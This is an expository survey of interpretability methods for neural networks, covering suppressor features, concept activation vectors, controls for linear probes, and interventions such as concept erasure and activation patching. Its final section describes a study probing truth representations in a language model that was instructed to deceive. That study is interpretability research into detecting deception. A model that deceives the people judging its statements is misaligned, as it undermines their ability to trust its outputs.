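Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested explanation methods on linear classifiers trained on 8 by 8 pixel images. The class affected two areas on the left, and an unrelated disturbance affected one of those areas and another on the right. They scored each method by how well it ranked class-related pixels above the rest. With a strong signal, the pattern approached a perfect AUROC, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. This scoring counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class, so a method that reported the classifier's weights exactly would lose points.

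*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems, using Tetris-like shapes on noisy backgrounds and sixteen explanation methods. In some images, neighbouring pixels shared their noise, so a network could use a pixel beside a shape to cancel noise inside the shape. The shared noise usually made the explanations worse. When the shapes could also appear anywhere in the image, an edge detector that did not use the network did better than nearly all the methods. PatternNet, which extends the pattern to deep networks, did well on the linear problem but less well on most of the nonlinear ones.

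Gjølbye and colleagues proposed another extension, PatternLocal. It fits a local surrogate such as LIME, then computes the surrogate's pattern from training examples near the input. In their toy example, the classifier depends on the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₃ is a disturbance that also contaminates x₁ and x₂. LIME assigned x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none.

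The proof that x₃ gets exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it requires a wide neighbourhood. In the two-entry example, if s and d are normal and the examples are weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the pattern changes from (1, 0) to (0.67, −0.33). As the curve narrows further, the two numbers approach equal and opposite values, like the original weights.

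PatternLocal did better than other explanation methods on the nonlinear shape problems, although edge detectors matched or beat it on moving shapes with correlated noise. But Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings against the known answers, which users of real models don't have. The tuning also favours PatternLocal, which had four settings, over plain gradients, which had none.

The results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. The main score measured how far a method's importance would have to move to match the lesions, so lower was better. PatternLocal scored 0.166, compared with 0.101 for integrated gradients, which averages the network's slopes along a path from a blank image to the input. When the comparison included only regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best score, 0.102, but 83 percent of its importance still fell outside the lesions,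 compared with 54 percent for integrated gradients.

Attribution methods can also mislead when the network does use an informative feature. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The AUROC of the networks from the first setting fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common for both animals, which shows that they used the watermark to tell the animals apart.

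Five attribution methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three training settings. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the watermark area's relative importance, while the training setting explained at most 3 percent. Networks from the other two settings may also have responded to the watermark, and the analysis used absolute values, which don't show whether the watermark pushed the prediction towards "dog". Still, these maps would have been little help in identifying the networks that had learned the false clue.

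### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Doctors judge a model by whether the highlighted features make medical sense, and scientists look for new associations among them, so highlighting a suppressor, which has no such association, would mislead both. A high importance for a protected attribute such as gender could mean only that the model uses it to remove gender-related variation from other features.

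The case for crediting suppressors is that the network's output depends on them. Researchers have a related disagreement about which of two ways to fill in missing features for Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional version, which ignores the known features when filling in the rest. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version, because the interventional one runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application.

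These methods can give very different answers even for the predictor x₁ − x₂. If s is 1 and d is −1, then x₁ is 0, x₂ is −1 and the output is 1. The interventional Shapley value, with the average as its baseline, gives all the credit to x₂. The conditional version splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂, and the pattern gives none to x₂.

The pattern describes which features are associated with the output in the data, whereas a claim of reliance is about the effect of changing one feature alone. If a network computes x₁ − x₂, raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 1. The network therefore relies on x₂, so crediting this suppressor is correct.

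Haufe and colleagues point out that in an example like this, the model's output doesn't change with the suppressor, because x₁ changes too. That is true if someone changes the disturbance d itself, which alters both entries by the same amount. The network relies on the entry x₂ but not on the disturbance that x₂ records, so anyone claiming reliance has to specify which one they mean. In the medical case, an auditor would need to know both that changing the recorded sex while keeping the marker reading would change the predicted risk, and that men and women have the same predicted risk on average.

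### Credit among near-copies

Weights are also hard to interpret when two features are nearly identical. As with aliased attributes, the data determine little more than the sum of the two weights, and how that sum is split between them depends mostly on the penalty for large weights.

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. When a total weight of 1 is divided between two nearly identical features, that sum is 0.5 for an even split and 1 if one feature gets all the weight, so ridge splits the credit almost evenly. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for every split without negative weights, so small accidents of the sample can decide which feature gets the credit.

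Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.999. A network's output is half of each feature plus unrelated influences with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a researcher fits surrogates to samples of 100 inputs. Ridge minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of squared weights, and it gives each feature a weight of about 0.48 in nearly every sample. The lasso, which replaces ridge's penalty with 0.1 times the sum of absolute weights, drops one feature entirely in about 69 percent of samples and is equally likely to drop either one.

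If the network used only the first feature, ridge would still give the two features average weights of 0.48 and 0.47. Refitting on bootstrap samples would reveal the lasso's instability but not this error, because ridge splits the weight between the features in every sample. It is safer to report the total weight of the pair, or to change one feature alone and rerun the network.

### Concept activation vectors

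Researchers who study image networks often treat a probe's weights as a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in activation space that is supposed to represent a concept such as "horse". Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018. Their TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along this direction would raise the network's output for that class.

The usual evidence that a CAV represents its concept is the probe's accuracy. To test this evidence, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built misaligned probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50. For horses, the procedure was:

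1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Collect 50 images without horses that the probe wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses.

The second probe's training data contained no horses. Across all the concepts, such probes still detected the real object with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. As in Klein's experiments, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to what it measured.

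The two kinds of probe also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from correlated features. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because the second probe's positive examples were chosen using the first. The second would therefore tend to resemble the first whatever the first had learned.

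The paper proposes three kinds of alignment measure. Hard accuracy tests the probe on images with randomly replaced backgrounds. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's score that comes from the object's area. Flipping an image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing its background changes the activations, and augmentation robustness measures how little of that change lies along the concept activation vector (CAV). The table gives the first two measures as percentages, with ordinary accuracy for comparison.

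| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Pattern (difference of averages) | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Same, with equal weights at every position | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

The pattern does no better than the standard classifier. It removes suppressors, which are unrelated to the concept, but keeps a pasture behind a horse because the pasture is correlated with the concept. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the edited images looking artificial.

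Robustness scores need a baseline, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The probed layer has about 100,000 entries, so a random direction would score about 0.997. The standard classifier's score of 0.938 for replaced backgrounds is worse than a random direction's, even though it looks high.

An imperfect CAV can still carry some information about its concept. In photographs of dogs, a small step along the "dog" direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70 percent of the time and that of most other classes roughly 50 percent of the time.

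### The angle between concept and shortcut

If a researcher suspects a particular shortcut, a second probe can look for it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes comparing the weights of a concept probe, w_c, with those of a shortcut probe, w_s:

entanglement = |w_c·w_s| / (length of w_c × length of w_s)

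This is the absolute cosine of the angle between them.

Singh trained two language models, each with about a billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of short texts. In one version, most negative examples were in capitals and most positive ones in lower case. When 99 percent of the training examples followed this rule, Llama 3.2 1B classified 49.0 percent of ordinary texts correctly, compared with 93.2 percent without the shortcut. In another version, the label determined whether a text began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2". In a later comparison, Llama's entanglement was 0.28 for capitals and below 0.01 for speaker labels, although a probe could decode the speaker almost perfectly.

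Penalising entanglement during training improved accuracy on ordinary text for capitals. It also helped on a different task, where the shortcut was word overlap between two sentences, but not for speaker labels. The gain was exactly 10.0 percentage points in all four successful cases, a coincidence that should be checked by replication. The curves plotted for other random seeds are also labelled "illustrative".

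Entanglement also didn't consistently match the harm. Singh varied how common each shortcut was, and at the 99 percent level, Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower without the speaker shortcut than with it, but only 15 points lower without the word-overlap shortcut. Entanglement was around 0.1 to 0.15 in both cases.

The entanglement measure compares two probes but doesn't measure how the network uses either direction. If one activation entry holds the concept, another holds the shortcut, and the network adds them, the probe weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Entanglement is then 0, even though the network relies on both. In a second network, x₁ is the concept plus the shortcut, x₂ is the shortcut alone, and the output is x₁ − x₂. The concept probe is (1, −1) and the shortcut probe is (0, 1), so entanglement is 0.71, but changing the shortcut in the text would leave the output unchanged.

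## Comparing a probe with controls and untrained networks

Interpreting a probe's weights only makes sense if its accuracy reflects something the network has learned, and accuracy alone can't show that. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe on the activation of the language model Qwen3-1.7B just before it begins to answer a question. For questions the model failed to answer correctly, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, with 89.4 percent accuracy. But predicting a wrong answer every time would have been right 73.2 percent of the time, and a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 82.0 percent, so only the remaining 7.4 points can be credited to the activations.

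### Shuffled labels

The easiest comparison is to shuffle the labels across examples and retrain the probe. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the activations, accuracy on held-out examples should fall to chance. If it stays higher, something in the procedure is inflating it. For example, a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test accuracy will tend to score above chance even with shuffled labels. Kazei took the best of 29 layers and concluded from a shuffled-label test that margins of about one percentage point are not evidence of anything.

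The shuffling should preserve any pattern that the researcher wants to rule out as an explanation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole label sequences between inputs, so a probe could still learn how labels depend on position in the sequence. On a task with nested brackets, probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged between 24.15 and 24.32 percent, close to the 24.23 percent achievable from position alone. Probes trained on the real labels reached 100 percent.

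Almost any real association, including a misleading one, lets a probe do better than it would with shuffled labels. For example, the probe for "lives in North" on the lender's network is right 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent with shuffled labels, even though the network has discarded the postcode.

### Random labels for each word

A probe can also succeed by memorising words. If "table" is nearly always a noun, a probe for parts of speech can learn to recognise "table" and answer "noun", whether or not the network represents nouns as a category. The random-label experiment in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how easily probes do this. In this control task, each word is randomly assigned one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task and keeps it wherever it appears. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as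 its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

The table gives their results, in percent, for ELMo, a 2018 language model. The untrained layers have random weights but receive ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer | Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
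| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two first-layer probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the nonlinear one could have achieved this largely by memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) presents a description-length measure as an alternative that doesn't require such tuning.

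Selectivity is better understood as a property of the probe and the activations together, so low selectivity does not always mean that the probe is too powerful. If an activation had a separate entry for every word, even a linear probe could look up any tag, random or real. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task on these grounds. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of fitting a classifier to its activations, reached 74.48 percent on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it would be the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang also consider the activations when they interpret the difference between ELMo's layers, suggesting that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

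Researchers can adapt the control to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. A probe that recognised only position would do as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

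### A classifier that never sees the network

Another baseline is a classifier trained on surface features of the prompt. Kazei used four of these and counted only the probe's margin over the strongest. The first used counts of words and word pairs. The second used eight simple features, such as the question's length and whether it mentions a year. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a category for expected difficulty.

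The 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and facts from after the model's training cutoff. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent:

| What the probe predicts | Most common label | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, obscure facts only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Fact from after the cutoff | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | +3.0 |
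| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Same, after the cutoff only | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

The cutoff probe is the most accurate of the five, but the question's wording alone gives nearly the same accuracy, usually because it names a year. The refusal probe has a more convincing margin. The corresponding margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, where the difference is within the variation between test folds.

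For correctness probes, the result depends on the model. On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, the margin was 4.4 points for Qwen and 24.9 for Llama. A researcher who had studied only Qwen might have concluded that correctness probes on small models detect only the wording of the question.

The margins also depend on who grades the answers. Qwen graded its own, and when Kazei substituted grades from another model with web search, the refusal probe's margin over the word-count baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points. (The first figure differs slightly from the table because Kazei refitted the baseline.)

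A probe's margin over these prompt baselines shows that the network has made the information easier to extract than the baselines did. It can't show that the information was absent from the prompt, since a sufficiently good text classifier could match any probe. Kazei acknowledges that a stronger text classifier might reduce the margin.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmark contamination, where a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. One way to look for contamination is to train a probe to separate suspect texts from texts the model hasn't seen. On WikiMIA, a common dataset for this purpose, a classifier with no access to the model separated the two groups with about 85.5 percent accuracy, because they come from different periods and differ in topic and style. When both groups came from the same text collection, the Pile, the classifier's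 accuracy was near chance, at 49.0 to 52.1 percent. A successful probe on WikiMIA is therefore poor evidence of memorisation.

Braun also found that subtracting a baseline can create false positives. In simulations with no contamination, a test at the 5 percent level wrongly reported contamination 3 percent of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99 percent of the time when it had 1,200. With a fixed number of examples, the larger baseline's weights were estimated less precisely and its accuracy fell from 65 to 57 percent, which made the probe look better by comparison. Kazei's word-count baseline probably has this weakness too, since it has far more features than the probe's 16 dimensions. But the baseline with eight features reached 80.3 percent on refusals, so the probe's advantage doesn't depend on a baseline with too many features.

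Braun addresses this by comparing the probe's accuracy at different layers, since a baseline subtracted equally from every layer cancels out. This requires an estimate of how surface differences alone would affect each layer, which Braun obtained by splitting the unseen texts into two groups that differed on a surface feature. Applied to a model that had trained on test questions seven times, the method gave p = 0.0075. However, the estimated surface effect varied so much between random splits that p rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the variation. The result was also not significant for a model that had seen the questions 50 times.

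### The embedding layer

A language model first replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers called its embedding. At this stage, the model hasn't combined information from different tokens. If a probe on the embeddings does as well as a probe on a later layer, the later probe's success doesn't show that the layers in between computed anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied this comparison to an earlier claim that language models contain a map of the world. It fitted linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and probes on later layers did only slightly better.

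The embeddings are a product of training, so this comparison can't separate what the network learned from what it was given. An R² of 0.45 means the embeddings already encoded a good deal of geographic information. The comparison also doesn't account for the architecture's contribution, because layers with random weights can combine tokens in ways that help a probe.

### Random weights and the dead salmon

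A researcher can measure how much the architecture contributes to a result by repeating the whole analysis on the same network with random weights. This control can expose false findings like those from a 2009 experiment, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

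*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this with BERT, a language model. The experiment ran BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then tested whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

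Chance could explain the correlations. About ten of 200 tests on pure noise would have p-values below 0.05, and the paper deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests that would probably have removed the correlations. The probe's success may have a different cause. Random layers scramble the words of a review but preserve much of the information about them, so a probe can still learn which patterns go with words like "terrible".

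The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

1. Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher hasn't corrected for multiple tests.
2. Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
3. Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with aliased labels.
4. Mismatch between measure and claim: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, such as presenting decodability as evidence that the network computes a concept.

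The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. Ordinary statistical corrections address the estimation error, and comparisons with random networks address much of the mismatch. The paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem because better estimates don't remove it. In its example, two internal units each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only the first unit, only the second, or both reproduces every output. Forcing either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both units matter.

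More generally, the paper treats any explanation as a surrogate model that answers questions about the network. The best explanation e has the smallest average error

L(e) = E[D(q(network), S(q))]

where q is a question about the network, q(network) is the true answer, S(q) is the answer according to e, and D measures the difference between them. The average runs over the questions that the researcher has chosen. For a probe, these concern only how labels vary with activations, not what happens when someone changes an activation.

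### Testing against randomised networks

The paper turns the comparison with random weights into a formal test. The researcher picks a score, such as the probe's held-out accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network and for B copies with freshly drawn random weights. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random networks, the result is significant at the 5 percent level only if the trained network beats all of them, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. A single random network that matches it raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 0.0099, and it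 stays below 0.05 even if four of them match or beat the trained network.

Testing every layer separately requires more random networks. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would require p below about 0.0042. That takes at least 239 random networks. Scoring each network, trained or random, by the accuracy of its best layer requires fewer, because there is only one test.

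The paper used 100 random networks in each of three experiments. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random versions, and the effects were much smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest. In the geography experiment, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and the R² of probes on them fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. Probes on the trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than those on the random networks, so training contributed something beyond the embeddings.

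A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. According to the paper, much of the information about parts of speech is available from the embeddings and remains after random layers. The sentiment result comes from only 1,000 sentences, and the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random networks.

The test is easy to pass, as the paper says, because randomising everything removes all the effects of training at once. The paper suggests narrower comparisons, such as randomising one block of layers. It also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but this doesn't help with most linear probes. A probe trained with no penalty or a ridge penalty can rotate its weights to match and make the same predictions.

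### Early checkpoints

Probing checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, shows when information becomes decodable. This control is the hardest to use because someone must have kept the checkpoints, and few developers release them. Pythia is an exception, with 154 public checkpoints per model.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used Pythia-6.9B to study prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is". By step 512, about 0.4 percent of the way through training, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. Probes on the prompt's tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance, so neither the wording nor the fitting procedure explains the probe's accuracy.

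At the same step, the model itself still chose between the two verb forms at chance. He and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the model's last matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each word and was still developing. An early checkpoint can therefore rule out the architecture alone as the reason a concept is decodable, but the step at which a probe succeeds doesn't show when the model starts to use the concept.

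### Decodable but useless

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether networks encode properties that their training task doesn't require. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one experiment, they kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then tested whether a probe could distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. They repeated the experiment with the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object.

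The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy for one of the networks. Guessing would give 50%. The ordinary training data were the same size as the restricted data.

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe's training and test sets used different words for each property, so memorising words doesn't explain the results. Much of the accuracy came from word embeddings trained on other text. Without these embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to 63.8 percent with ordinary data and 63.1 percent with past tense only. Both figures were still above chance and nearly equal.

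In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings and inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks encoded less of this information.

Comparisons with embeddings or random networks might explain some of these results, but a probe can pass every comparison and still find something the network doesn't use. Suppose a network learns to tell whether a string of 20 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and stores the answer in one activation entry. Someone then retrains only the last layer to report the string's first digit, which sets the weight on that entry to zero. A probe for "odd" is still right every time. If it were trained on shuffled labels, or on a random label for each string, it would be at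 chance on new strings. Linear classifiers on the digits or their embeddings would also be at chance, because no single digit carries any information about whether the total is odd. Probes on modest-sized random networks, or on checkpoints from before the network learned the task, would do little better. Yet changing the entry from "odd" to "even" wouldn't change any of the network's outputs.

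## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the concept

Changing an activation and rerunning the network is an intervention, and it serves the same purpose as a randomised experiment in economics. An economist who assigns a treatment by lottery makes it unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome. But each person either gets the treatment or doesn't, so the economist can compare only group averages. A researcher can run a network on the same input with and without the change. Unless the network samples its output at random, the difference between the two outputs is the exact effect of the change for that input.

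It is hard to know exactly what an intervention changed. Even a flawless trial of a pill that combines two drugs measures the effect of the pill, but can't show which drug worked. Researchers can sometimes change a single attribute of the input text, but many concepts can't be changed in the text without changing something else. They therefore edit the network's activations instead, and usually use a probe to choose the edit, but the probe may have misidentified the concept.

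### Removing a direction

The simplest edit deletes what one linear probe reads. If w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The researcher passes h′ to the rest of the network and measures how much performance drops on the network's own task. Almost any damage to an activation lowers performance somewhat, so the drop is evidence that the network relies on the concept only if it clearly exceeds the drop from removing a random direction.

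Removing one probe's direction from the activation often leaves the concept readable. In the earlier suppressor example, the activation's entries were x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the perfect probe for the concept s was x₁ − x₂. Removing that direction leaves s/2 + d in both entries, and a new probe can still use them to explain 20 percent of the variance in s.

*Null It Out* (2020) addresses this with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and continues until no probe beats guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round removes everything left, including the disturbance d.

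In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties the language model BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from the final activations, passed the result to the word-prediction layer, and ran two controls. The first removed as many random directions as INLP had. The second gave the model the correct labels for the property as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer, to test whether losing that property alone could explain any worsening in the predictions.

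Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, compared with 89.7 percent after random removal. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85.1 percent accuracy, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2 percent. Elazar and colleagues conclude that this part of the model doesn't use phrase boundaries, though earlier layers may. Probe accuracy didn't predict how much removing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy, but the comparison covered only six properties.

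### Closed-form erasure

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs no repetition. It calculates the smallest linear edit that gives every class the same average activation, which is enough to defeat every linear probe. The general method rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions that vary with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this reduces to

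h′ = h − u × (w·(h − μ)) / (w·u)

where w now holds the weights of a least-squares probe, u is the difference between the two classes' average activations, and μ is the overall average. The edit measures the concept with the probe's weights but subtracts it along the difference in averages. In the suppressor example, it leaves d in both entries, so the concept is gone and the disturbance survives. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE and plain removal of the difference in averages coincide when the activation's entries have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation.

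The choice of method can change the conclusion. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. The table gives word accuracy in percent. Before any edit, it was 94.1.

| Property removed | INLP | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
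| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For grammatical relations, INLP made 779 projections, although BERT's activations have only 768 entries. Random removal on that scale did more damage than INLP, so the first two INLP results are not evidence that BERT relies on the properties. LEACE removed 41 directions and did more damage than its random control in all three cases. This supports the claim that BERT uses the properties, but the loss for grammatical relations was about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original study. A single projection per class along the differences in averages gave similar results to LEACE. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space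 less.

Because LEACE does so little incidental damage, researchers can apply it at every layer. *LEACE* reports using it this way to erase part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, a language model whose prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte of text. Random removal left the error at 0.69, while LEACE raised it to 1.73. A method that does more incidental damage raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 achievable from token frequencies alone. A researcher using only that method would have overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

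### Patching activations and adding directions

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activation at one place.
2. Run it on a target input, such as "The Colosseum is in", but substitute the saved activation at that place.
3. Check whether the output moves towards the source's answer, here from "Rome" to "Paris".

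If it does, the network uses something in that activation. To show that it uses the landmark's location, the researcher also needs sources that differ from the target in other ways but share its location, and these should leave the answer alone. A narrower version patches only one direction v of length 1, which changes the target activation to

h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v

Researchers can also add a multiple of the concept's proposed direction to the activation, without using a source input. The result is evidence that the network uses the concept if the output changes as the concept predicts, subtracting the direction has the opposite effect, and random directions of the same length have neither effect. This evidence is weaker than a successful patch, because a large addition can push the activation outside its normal range, where the network may respond to a direction it ordinarily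 ignores. A match between the new output and a precise prediction strengthens the evidence, as in the Othello experiments, where the prediction came from the altered board.

### Depth in bracket strings

Three recent studies compared what a probe could decode with what an intervention changed. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer Transformers to predict nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Linear probes could partly decode the nesting depth (the number of open brackets), with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. They decoded the distance between brackets in the nesting structure less accurately.

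Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the networks trained on harder strings. Removing the eight distance directions, out of 64 in the activation, lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. By contrast, blocking the network's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random attention link.

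The conclusion that the network doesn't use depth or distance is too strong, though. The probes read the final layer's output, after attention had found the matching bracket. If the removal happened there too, it couldn't have disrupted the search. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys that guide attention, the share of attention on the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They acknowledge that attention probably uses these directions. The null result therefore applies only to the last step of the computation.

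### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between decodability and causality in a Transformer that counts black squares and rectangles in an image. The network has an activation for each image patch and one for a summary position, and it uses the summary activation to give the answer.

In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from image patches containing an object, yet these patches affected the answer. When Huang and Chang replaced an object's activation in a one-object image with the same object's activation from a two-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on object patches were over 90 percent accurate, but replacing those patches' activations did not change the answer. At the summary position, probe accuracy was above 90 percent by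 the middle layers, but replacing the activation had no effect until the last layers.

The final-layer result clearly shows that a probe can decode information the network no longer needs, since those patches have already passed on their contribution. The middle-layer result is harder to interpret because the probe had to predict the exact count, from 1 to 10, while patching transferred the entire activation. The activation might have carried only a partial signal, such as the presence of another object elsewhere. That would also explain why patches from images with three or four objects often raised the answer without restoring the full count.

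### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged statements under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, drawn here from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

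Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

The probe's direction did matter, since removing all of it flipped 18 percent of answers. But the weights were a poor guide to which features were responsible for that effect. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which also depends on how active each feature is, removing them flipped 17.6 percent.

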